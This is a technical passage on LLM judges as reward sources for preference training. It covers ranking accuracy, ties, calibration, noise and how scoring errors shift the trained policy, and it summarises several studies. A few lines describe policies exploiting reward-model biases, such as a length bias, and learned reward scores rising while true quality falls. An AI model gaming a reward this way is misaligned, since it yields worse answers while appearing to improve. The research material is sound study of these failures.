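This Z varies by prompt and is only an estimate. The developer could skip the quantiles and estimate Z(x) for the original scores in the same way. Either estimate can go wrong if the best score is rare. Suppose 5% of responses score 1, the others score 0.5, and beta is 0.1. The break-even score is 0.71, but there is a 60% chance that none of ten samples scores 1, in which case the developer would estimate the break-even score as 0.5. Matrenok and colleagues didn't test the formula for few-valued scores, and they leave open how much its errors matter.

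A developer can also reduce ties before training by averaging many judgements or using the judge's probabilities. But QRPO then turns every small difference in score into a difference in rank, even when it is only noise in the judge's grades.

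## How accurate are the scores?

Errors in a judge's scores harm some training methods more than others, so whether a score is accurate enough depends on what the method takes from it. Four properties matter:

- *Order within a prompt*: the better of two responses to the same prompt has the higher score.
- *Gap size*: the difference between two scores is in proportion to the difference in quality.
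- *Comparability across prompts*: a given score stands for the same quality on every prompt.
- *Stability*: scoring the same response again gives the same result.

A judge can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose responses A and B answer one prompt, C and D answer another, and three judges score all four:

| | A | B | C | D | Correlation with trusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
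| Trusted scores | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Bunched judge | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Shifted judge | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Reversed judge | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The bunched judge orders both pairs correctly but shrinks gaps of 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.02. The shifted judge gets both gaps right but scores one prompt's responses too low and the other's too high. The reversed judge correctly gives the first prompt's responses higher scores overall but puts both pairs in the wrong order. DPO would learn the right preferences from the shifted judge and the opposite ones from the reversed judge. But a developer who checked only the correlation across all responses would choose the reversed judge.

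The methods in the earlier sections need different properties:

| Use of the scores | Order | Gap size | Comparability across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling pairs for DPO | Needed | | |
| Converting scores to quantiles (QRPO) | Needed | | |
| Comparing a group of responses (GRPO) | Needed | Relative sizes | |
| Selecting or weighting pairs by score gap | Needed | Needed | |
| Putting the gap in the loss (ODPO, RPO, REBEL) | Needed | Needed | |
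| Training on single responses (UNA, DRO) | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Discarding poor responses, or putting scores in the prompt | Needed | | Needed |

Methods that use score gaps also need a given gap, such as 0.2, to reflect the same difference in quality on every prompt, even if scores are higher on some prompts than on others.

Every method needs the scores to be somewhat stable. Suppose a judge adds random noise to each score, and the true gap between two responses equals the noise's standard deviation. Scoring each response once then puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging four scores for each response lowers this to 8%, but it can't remove an error that the judge repeats every time.

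### Why a good correlation can hide poor choices

Real judges have a milder form of the reversed judge's problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, a 2025 model, could pick the best of four responses to a prompt. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the responses came from two sizes of Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from the dataset.

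The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Much of the agreement was therefore about which prompts had good responses in general, which is irrelevant to a preference pair because both of its responses answer the same prompt.

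GPT-5 gave the best response the highest score for 31.6% of prompts, with ties broken at random, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Landesberg also measured *recovery*, the judge's improvement over a random choice as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, if a random choice has an average quality of 0.60, the judge's choice has 0.65 and the best response has 0.80, recovery is 25%. GPT-5's recovery was 21%.

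Ties caused much of this. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied, compared with 16% in the reference scores. When its scores for a pair differed, their order was correct 67.6% of the time.

Landesberg next showed GPT-5 two responses together and asked which was better. This test included 3,662 pairs to which GPT-5 had given tied scores when rating each response separately, but whose reference scores differed. GPT-5 picked a winner for 98% of them, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66% on the pairs with the smallest reference gaps to 94% on those with the largest. So GPT-5 could tell many of these responses apart, even though it had scored them equally.

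On all 7,000 pairs in the test, direct comparison raised recovery from 21% to 61%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test that compared every pair among four responses and accounted for the tokens used. This was true for GPT-4.1 mini and, in a small trial, for GPT-5.

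Other judges varied widely on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation within prompts was lower for every judge. This within-prompt correlation doesn't predict recovery perfectly either, since Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more than GPT-4.1 mini despite a lower correlation. A developer who plans to choose between responses should test those choices directly.

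The test should also use responses that are hard to tell apart. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge hadn't changed. In preference training, the same policy often writes both responses, so the differences can be small. In a pilot with four responses from a single model, the correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2%, though these figures are imprecise because the pilot had just 24 prompts.

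### Inflated and unstable scores

GPT-5's ties are typical of judges that see one response at a time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models score the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. Each model scored every response ten times, with the usual random sampling.

The judges gave high scores to both chosen and rejected responses. On a ten-point scale, chosen responses often averaged above 8, and two of the largest judges gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong when judged on their own.

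The scores were also unstable. When scoring the same response repeatedly, the most consistent judges gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50% of the time. Since most scores fell within a narrow range, a change of one point could easily tie two responses or reverse their order.

A finer scale helped, but less than one might hope. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4's preferences as the correct answers:

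| Scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

Doubling the number of grades removed about a third of the ties. Most of the pairs this separated ended up in the right order, but the share of all pairs in the wrong order rose too.

### Reading the probabilities behind a grade

A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it, and GPT-5 used about 20 of 101 possible scores. A developer with access to the judge's token probabilities can get a finer score by averaging over all the grades it might have given:

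score = the sum, over all grades, of grade × P(grade)

Suppose a judge has a 55% chance of giving response A an 8, a 40% chance of giving it a 9 and a 5% chance of giving it a 7. For response B, the chances are 60% for an 8, 35% for a 7 and 5% for a 9. The most likely grade for both is an 8, so comparing only the most likely grades would produce a tie. The average grades are 8.35 for A and 7.70 for B, so A scores higher. Averaging also gives the same result every time, because it uses the probabilities rather than one sampled grade.

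Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with two others. One asks the judge whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The other trains a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations. The average accuracies on ten sets of preference pairs were:

| Judge | Plain grade, 1 to 10 | Average grade | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
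|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Ties between plain grades count as half right here. Average grades were the best or joint best choice for three judges, but they made Qwen3 14B less accurate and failed completely with Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging that didn't follow the instruction to output only a grade. The probe worked with all three judges that Girrbach and colleagues tried it on, but it needs preference pairs for training.

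Order and gap size need separate tests because a score can do well on one and poorly on the other. With Phi-4, the probability of "yes" ordered pairs slightly better than plain grades did. But most of its values were close to 0 or 1, and its correlation with trusted ratings of single responses was 0.52, compared with 0.59 for both plain and average grades. It would therefore be a reasonable source of DPO labels but a poor source of target gaps.

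### When scores and comparisons disagree

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) averaged grades to reduce conflicts between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. They counted a conflict when the higher-scoring response lost or tied the comparison, or when one of two responses with equal scores won it. With five grades, the conflict rate was 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. Switching to a 100-point scale and averaging the grades lowered these rates to 14.9% and 22.6%.

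The published formula for the average grade exponentiates the judge's probabilities before rescaling them to sum to one. On a 100-point scale, a response certain to get a 90 would score about 51, and one certain to get a 10 would score about 50. Their order would stay the same, but the gap between them would shrink from 80 points to about 1. The accompanying text describes the usual calculation, which starts from logits (the raw outputs that a model converts into probabilities) and avoids this problem.

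Pairwise comparisons can also contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores can match all three results. The same is true if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Llama 3.1 70B produced at least one such contradiction in 7.2% of groups of four responses and 15.2% of groups of five. Wang and colleagues had the model compare each pair in both orders, added the probabilities of each outcome (win, tie or loss) across the two orders, and took the most likely one. This lowered the rates to 1.9% and 4.4%.

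Finer scores also produced better training data in DPO runs on pairs from 5,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 20.5% with averaged 100-point grades and 19.1% with plain five-point grades. For Qwen2.5 7B, the win rates were 18.5% and 16.8%. These gains are small compared with the reduction in conflicts.

### What calibration can and can't fix

Finer scores can still be systematically too high or too low. Scores are *calibrated* if they match the share of responses that are correct, so that 80% of the responses that score 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort responses into ten bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct responses. The average absolute difference, weighted by the number of responses in each bin, is the *expected calibration error*.

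Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful score. If 60% of all responses are correct, a judge that gives every response 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish any response from another.

The usual remedy for a miscalibrated judge is to fit a correction on a small set of labelled responses. *Platt scaling* has only two numbers to fit, a and b:

calibrated score = σ(a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b)

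Here *p* is the raw score. Changing *b* moves all the scores up or down, and changing *a* spreads them out or draws them together.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) adjusts a judge's grades so that their distribution matches that of human grades. If a judge gives 60% of responses a 4 or lower and people give 60% a 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. Across five datasets, this lowered the judges' median error by 31%, to about half a point on a five-point scale. Using 200 human labels worked about as well as using all of them.

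Calibration didn't improve the order of responses. Subasic and colleagues tried many calibration methods, and the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 before and after. Most of these methods can't reverse the order of two responses, because the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. Landesberg found the same when choosing between responses. Calibration raised the correlation across all responses by about 23% on average, but recovery changed by no more than half a percentage point.

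Calibration can bring a cheap judge's error closer to an expensive one's. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, initially had a larger error than GPT-5, and calibration closed 84% of the gap. It closed less of the gap for most of the other smaller judges and widened it for one.

Every method did poorly on BiGGen Bench, a collection of varied tasks that each have their own rubric. A single correction averages over all the tasks, so it can't fix a judge that scores some tasks too low and others too high. The shifted judge in the first example has this fault and would need a separate correction for each prompt, but few developers have enough labels for that.

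### Training on calibrated scores

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a calibrated judge as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge is a model of about 26 billion parameters from their company, FuturixAI. It is based on Qwen3.8-27B, with an added output layer trained to choose between options. The reward for an answer to a mathematics problem takes four steps:

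1. The judge receives the problem and the policy's answer, but no reference answer, and a question about whether the final answer is correct.
2. It outputs a probability for "correct" and one for "incorrect" without generating any text.
3. It answers again with the options in reverse order. Averaging the two results removes any bias towards the option listed first.
4. Platt scaling turns the average into the reward.

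Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept it fixed during training. The scaling lowers a raw probability of 0.80 to 0.71. They also built a second judge from the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B, using the probabilities of its answer tokens and following the same steps. That judge was more overconfident, and its correction lowers 0.80 to 0.55.

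They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps, changing only the reward. MATH500 is a test of 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary Qwen judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated Decision Rewards | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training on the judge's scores worked as well as training on the answer key. Training on random rewards barely helped, so the improvement came from the information in the scores.

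The results don't show whether the improvement came from calibration, because the ordinary judge had the same calibration step and no policy was trained on uncalibrated scores. The new judge's lead of 1.3 points over the ordinary one could also be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1). GRPO isn't the best test of calibration, because it compares answers only with others to the same problem. A loss that uses single responses would depend much more on scores that mean the same thing on every prompt.

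The new judge was better calibrated on the policy's own answers, with an expected calibration error of 0.074 compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. It also ranked answers better. When only one of the policy's eight answers to a problem was correct, the new judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. Better ranking could have only a limited effect on training, because in 57% of groups the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect.

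The calibration didn't hold everywhere. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the policy usually failed. The judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the answer key, though this difference too could be due to chance. In a separate test on code, only 74% of the answers with a raw score above 0.9 were correct. Fitting the correction on 100 labelled code examples reduced the calibration error from 0.162 for the raw scores to 0.090.

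A judge's calibration is specific to the kind of data it was measured on, so a developer has to check it again when the problems change. These results also come from only one run per reward, with a small policy and a judge about 15 times its size.

### Does a good judge have to be expensive?

Scoring can take more compute than training, so the price of a judge matters. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the kind of yes/no decisions that rubrics require. The judges checked citations in a long report on 25 varied topics. About 60% of the cited claims had planted faults, such as a wrong date or a source on another subject.

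A judge had to make 1,248 decisions, two for each of 624 citations: whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. Six language models proposed reference answers, and a human reviewer checked all of them and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

The table uses *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement with the correct answers that is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Costs are relative to the cheapest judge:

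| Judge | Cost | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

GPT-5-mini was the best judge of relevance and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had the highest kappa for support, but the judges' scores there were too close for the benchmark to rank them reliably. GPT-5-mini and Opus were also among the six models that proposed the correct answers, which may have raised their scores.

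Leung and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines the share of passed citations that are good with the share of good citations that pass. F1 can be misleading here because 79% of the sources were relevant. A rule that passed every citation would have a kappa of 0, but its F1 for relevance would be 0.885, higher than that of six of the eight judges.

Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. All eight were too strict about relevance, passing 43% to 72% of sources. When checking support, they rejected 18% to 47% of supported claims but caught at least 86% of the planted faults of every type. A policy trained on such scores would often go unrewarded for good citations and might learn to cite less.

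Scores are least trustworthy when the models disagree. In 44% of disagreements, only one of the six models differed from the rest. But no single model could reliably settle the disputed cases, since the models matched the human decision in only 38–85% of those about relevance and 43–67% of those about support. The rubric was partly at fault. Its instructions for relevance also asked whether the source provided supporting information, so the models split over sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. A clearer criterion might fix this problem, which a better model wouldn't necessarily do.

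The benchmark is one report with planted errors, and it tests the narrow task of checking claims against a source. An expensive judge may still be worth its price on tasks that require it to use its own knowledge.

### Correcting AI feedback with a few human labels

Calibration can't stop a judge from preferring the wrong response. If a judge favours long answers, a long answer may get the same score as a better short one, and any correction based on the score alone will treat them alike. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small set of human labels to correct the training loss.

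Survey statisticians have long used the same idea. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer summary in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, which people have also labelled, the judge picks the longer summary 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge's figure is 12 points too high on those 500 pairs, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 58%.

The corrected estimate combines the size of the AI dataset with the accuracy of the human one, but only if the judge is fairly good. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the 500 pairs, the standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on 40%, the standard error rises to 2.8 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

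Debiased DPO applies this correction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the human-labelled pairs

The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals the implicit gap in favour of the response the person chose, so subtracting it trains the policy to widen that gap.

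The weight w is needed because the human-labelled responses may come from a different model. If a kind of pair makes up 30% of the AI-labelled data but 10% of the human-labelled data, its weight is 3. Xia and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- Both datasets have the same mix of prompts.
- Any response that can appear in the AI-labelled data can also appear in the human-labelled data. No weight can make up for a kind of response that people never saw.
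- The human labels are the right standard, and follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Implicit rewards stay within fixed limits.

The last assumption matters because the correction for a disputed pair decreases linearly as the implicit gap grows. A policy free to widen that gap could therefore lower the loss without limit, whereas the ordinary DPO loss cannot fall below zero.

Under these conditions, Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the trained policy loses. The part due to limited human labels depends on the disagreement rate divided by their number, so halving the disagreement rate reduces that part as much as doubling the human labels. A second method, debiased IPO, avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption by directly estimating how often the policy's responses would beat the reference model's.

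Xia and colleagues tested the methods with judges that they had deliberately biased towards the first response, towards longer summaries, or towards text that the judge itself would be likely to write. Trusted labels covered 20% of the data. No person provided them, though: a sentiment classifier labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogues. The same models then measured the win rates:

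| Training | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AI and trusted labels mixed | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| Debiased DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO, trusted labels only, for all the data | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered between about a quarter and a half of the loss caused by the biased labels. A GPT model not used in training also preferred the debiased versions, by about two points on each of the two tasks it judged. With trusted labels for only 5% of the summary data, or about 740 prompts, the gain was 2.4 points according to Haiku and 0.4 according to GPT. Debiased IPO was less consistent. It improved the summaries by four points according to Haiku but made them slightly worse according to GPT.

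The main results don't include a policy trained on the small set of trusted labels alone, so they don't show that the AI labels were worth using. The biased judges disagreed with the trusted labels on 33–37% of pairs. In the example with 500 human labels, a judge that unreliable would make the estimate less precise than using no judge.

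## When is a score accurate enough to train on?

An error in a score matters only as much as it changes the policy, and the formula for the optimal policy shows how large that change is.

### How an error changes the optimal policy

Suppose a scorer gives each response its true reward plus an error. The optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(score/β), so the odds between responses A and B are

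π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] × exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β) × exp(e/β)

Here r is the true reward, and e is the error on A minus the error on B. The partition function cancels. The first two factors are the odds that perfect scores would produce, so the errors multiply those odds by exp(e/β):

| Difference in errors, e | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
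| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 20 | 22,000 |

A judge that scores both responses 0.2 too high does no harm, because the errors cancel and e is zero. But if a judge on a ten-point scale scores only one response a point too high, the error is 0.11 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. That multiplies the odds by 3 at a beta of 0.1 and by about 40 at 0.03. To keep the odds within a factor of k of their correct value, e must stay below β log k. For a factor of 2, e can be at most 0.07 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.02 at a beta of 0.03.

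A small beta also magnifies real differences, so a large factor isn't always harmful. Suppose two responses start equally likely, beta is 0.03 and the errors favour the worse response by 0.1. If the true gap is 0.6, the errors reduce the odds in favour of the better response from 485 million to 1 to 17 million to 1, which makes no practical difference. If the true gap is 0.05, the odds change from 5.3 to 1 in favour of the better response to 5.3 to 1 against it. With a small beta, the main danger is an error that changes which response has the highest score. A large beta reduces the effect of such errors, but it also limits how much the policy can gain from correct scores.

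In a loss that multiplies score gaps by η, as RPO's does, β/η takes the place of β. Sun and colleagues tried β from 0.003 to 0.01 and η from 10 to 30 in their online runs with a 70-billion-parameter model, so β/η was at most 0.001. At that value, an error of 0.01 in a score gap multiplies the optimal odds by about 22,000. Training stops long before the policy reaches the optimum, but it still moves the policy in that direction.

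### How often noise reverses a pair

DPO uses only the order of two scores, so an error does no damage unless it reverses the pair. Suppose each score contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and the true gap is Δ. The difference between the two noisy scores then has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of s√2. If a developer scores each response m times and averages the results, the chance of a reversed pair is

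Φ(−Δ√m / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When the gap equals the noise, this formula gives the error rates mentioned earlier, 24% for one scoring and 8% for four. With the noise at 0.1, the results for several gaps are:

| True gap | 1 scoring | 4 scorings | 16 scorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.2% | about 0 |

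Halving the gap in quality between two responses quadruples the number of scorings needed to rank them with the same reliability. Very close pairs therefore take many scorings to label correctly, but mislabeling them does the least harm because the two responses are almost equally good.

Averaging repeated scores removes only the errors that change from one scoring to the next. To look for errors that repetition would miss, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had three judges score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, five times each. The judges also scored 55 versions of each plan that had the same content but differed in order, wording or formatting. Gemini 3 Flash, which always chose its most probable output, gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, so a developer who only repeated the request would have measured no noise. Yet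 for medium-quality plans for five people, its scores for different versions of a plan had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale (a variance of 1.72).

### From pairwise accuracy to real improvement

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, connect a scorer's accuracy to what a policy gains from it. They assume that a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_r and σ. When a developer selects responses for high scores, only part of the increase in score is a real improvement. That part is

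σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

Wen and colleagues calculate the matching accuracy numerically, but for normal distributions it has a simple form:

pairwise accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ/σ_r) / π

The same assumptions also give the improvement from picking the highest-scoring of several responses, compared with picking by the true reward. It is the square root of the share above:

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the score increase that is real | Improvement compared with a perfect scorer |
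|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

In this model, training on any scorer with accuracy above 50% improves the responses on average. A less accurate scorer produces a smaller improvement, and its scores overstate that improvement more. If there is an accuracy below which training does harm, the harm must come from errors that are not independent noise, such as a bias toward long answers that a policy can learn to exploit.

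Wen and colleagues found signs of such errors in their own experiment. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect scorers, which gave 90 combinations. When one particular model was the true reward, stronger selection hardly ever lowered the true reward, as the noise model predicts, but with another model in that role, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every scorer. Scorers with similar accuracy could behave quite differently.

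### Training on a learned copy of the judge

In their experiment with a known judge, Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when a learned scorer replaces that judge. They trained a new reward model on the 120,000 preference pairs that the judge had labelled, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy. Then they ran online RPO twice, once with the judge's own scores and once with the learned model's. The judge compared the results with the starting model:

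| Training | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online RPO, true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| DPO on the judge's preference pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online RPO, learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Training on the learned reward model raised average reward by only 19% as much as training on the true judge did at 8B, and 8% as much at 70B. RLOO did no better with the learned model. As training continued, the learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, which independent noise cannot explain. Sun and colleagues used the true judge to pick the best checkpoint from each run, so the win rates overstate how well the learned model would work for a developer who had no other judge and would not know when to stop training.

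DPO trained on the same preference pairs and did far better, so the pairs contained enough information for a much larger improvement. DPO never needs a score for a new response, whereas in online training the learned reward model had to score whatever the policy wrote, including text unlike its training data. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend repeated online training when a strong reward model or an exact checker is available, and repeated rounds of offline training, with new preference data each round, when people supply the labels.

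The experiment doesn't show how accurate the scores must be for online training to help, because the paper doesn't report the accuracy of the learned models. It also tested only one simple recipe at each size. The 70B reward model used a different training loss from the 8B one, so its worse result may have nothing to do with size.

### Accuracy predicts selection better than training

A benchmark score would be a convenient threshold if it predicted how good the trained policy would be. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) checked this for its own benchmark. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score the one good response above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

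RewardBench 2 first tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection. Tülu 3 8B, before preference training, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Above a modest level of accuracy, a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to the result. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of DPO.

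Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. They had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or had been trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap, and scores on other reward-model benchmarks didn't reveal the problem either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model.

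Wen and colleagues also found that a scorer's accuracy predicts results better for selection than for training, though the difference was smaller. They divided the improvement from an imperfect scorer by the improvement from the true reward. The rank correlation between this ratio and pairwise accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Calibration error predicted the ratio much less well, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

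### Accurate scores can be too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this with *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores across the responses a policy might write to a given prompt. Online training makes a response more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average. If all the likely responses score almost the same, the policy has little to learn from, even when the scores rank them perfectly.

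Their first theorem sets a minimum on the time that training takes to raise the average true reward by a given amount. This minimum grows in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times longer. A second theorem shows how little accuracy may count. A scorer that orders every response correctly can be arbitrarily slow if it scores them 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and so on. A scorer that gets nearly every pair wrong can be fast if it gives one excellent response a much higher score than everything else. The second theorem assumes a separate parameter for every response, and both assume exact gradients, which no real training run has.

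Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO. ArmoRM's scores served as the true reward. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of responses by the policy itself and responses from UltraFeedback. A further scorer kept ArmoRM's order but squeezed its scores together. These are the properties of three of the five models, the squeezed scorer and ArmoRM itself, after rescaling to make the variances comparable:

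| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one learned model worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate scores also usually stayed closer to the starting model for a given true reward.

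After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of scorers, including one whose scores were deliberately compressed, which makes accuracy look less useful than it normally is.

Variance depends on the policy too, so no reward model is best for every policy. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the one that improved the true reward most differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate, had the highest variance every time. Training with it raised its scores the most, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

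If a judge's scores were uniformly compressed into a narrow range, GRPO would undo the compression, because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. This would also magnify any noise in the scores, so their spread is useful only if it is large compared with the noise.

### Some errors do no harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, but an online policy doesn't respond to every mistake equally. In a simple model of online training, the push on a response is

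its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort scoring errors by their effect. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average score, because the response won't gain probability. It also hardly matters if the policy almost never writes the response.

A scoring error can even help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and useless ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The average reward is 0.17. Training pushes each response up by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average. That push is 0.2 × 0.63, or 0.126, for the mediocre response, about 15 times the 0.008 for the excellent one. The policy comes to write mostly mediocre responses, and the excellent one may become rarer before it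 recovers. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent response becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that the true reward can cause an arbitrarily long delay compared with this faulty score if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

Scoring errors are harmful when they favour bad responses. The worst error is to score a bad response above the best one. Even a middling score for a bad response can do damage if the policy generates that response often, because training may stall at that response.

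Shang and colleagues tested whether ignoring harmless ranking mistakes when measuring accuracy helps in choosing a reward model. They trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each. Their adjusted accuracy doesn't count a ranking mistake when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so it can't yet reliably predict which reward model will work best.

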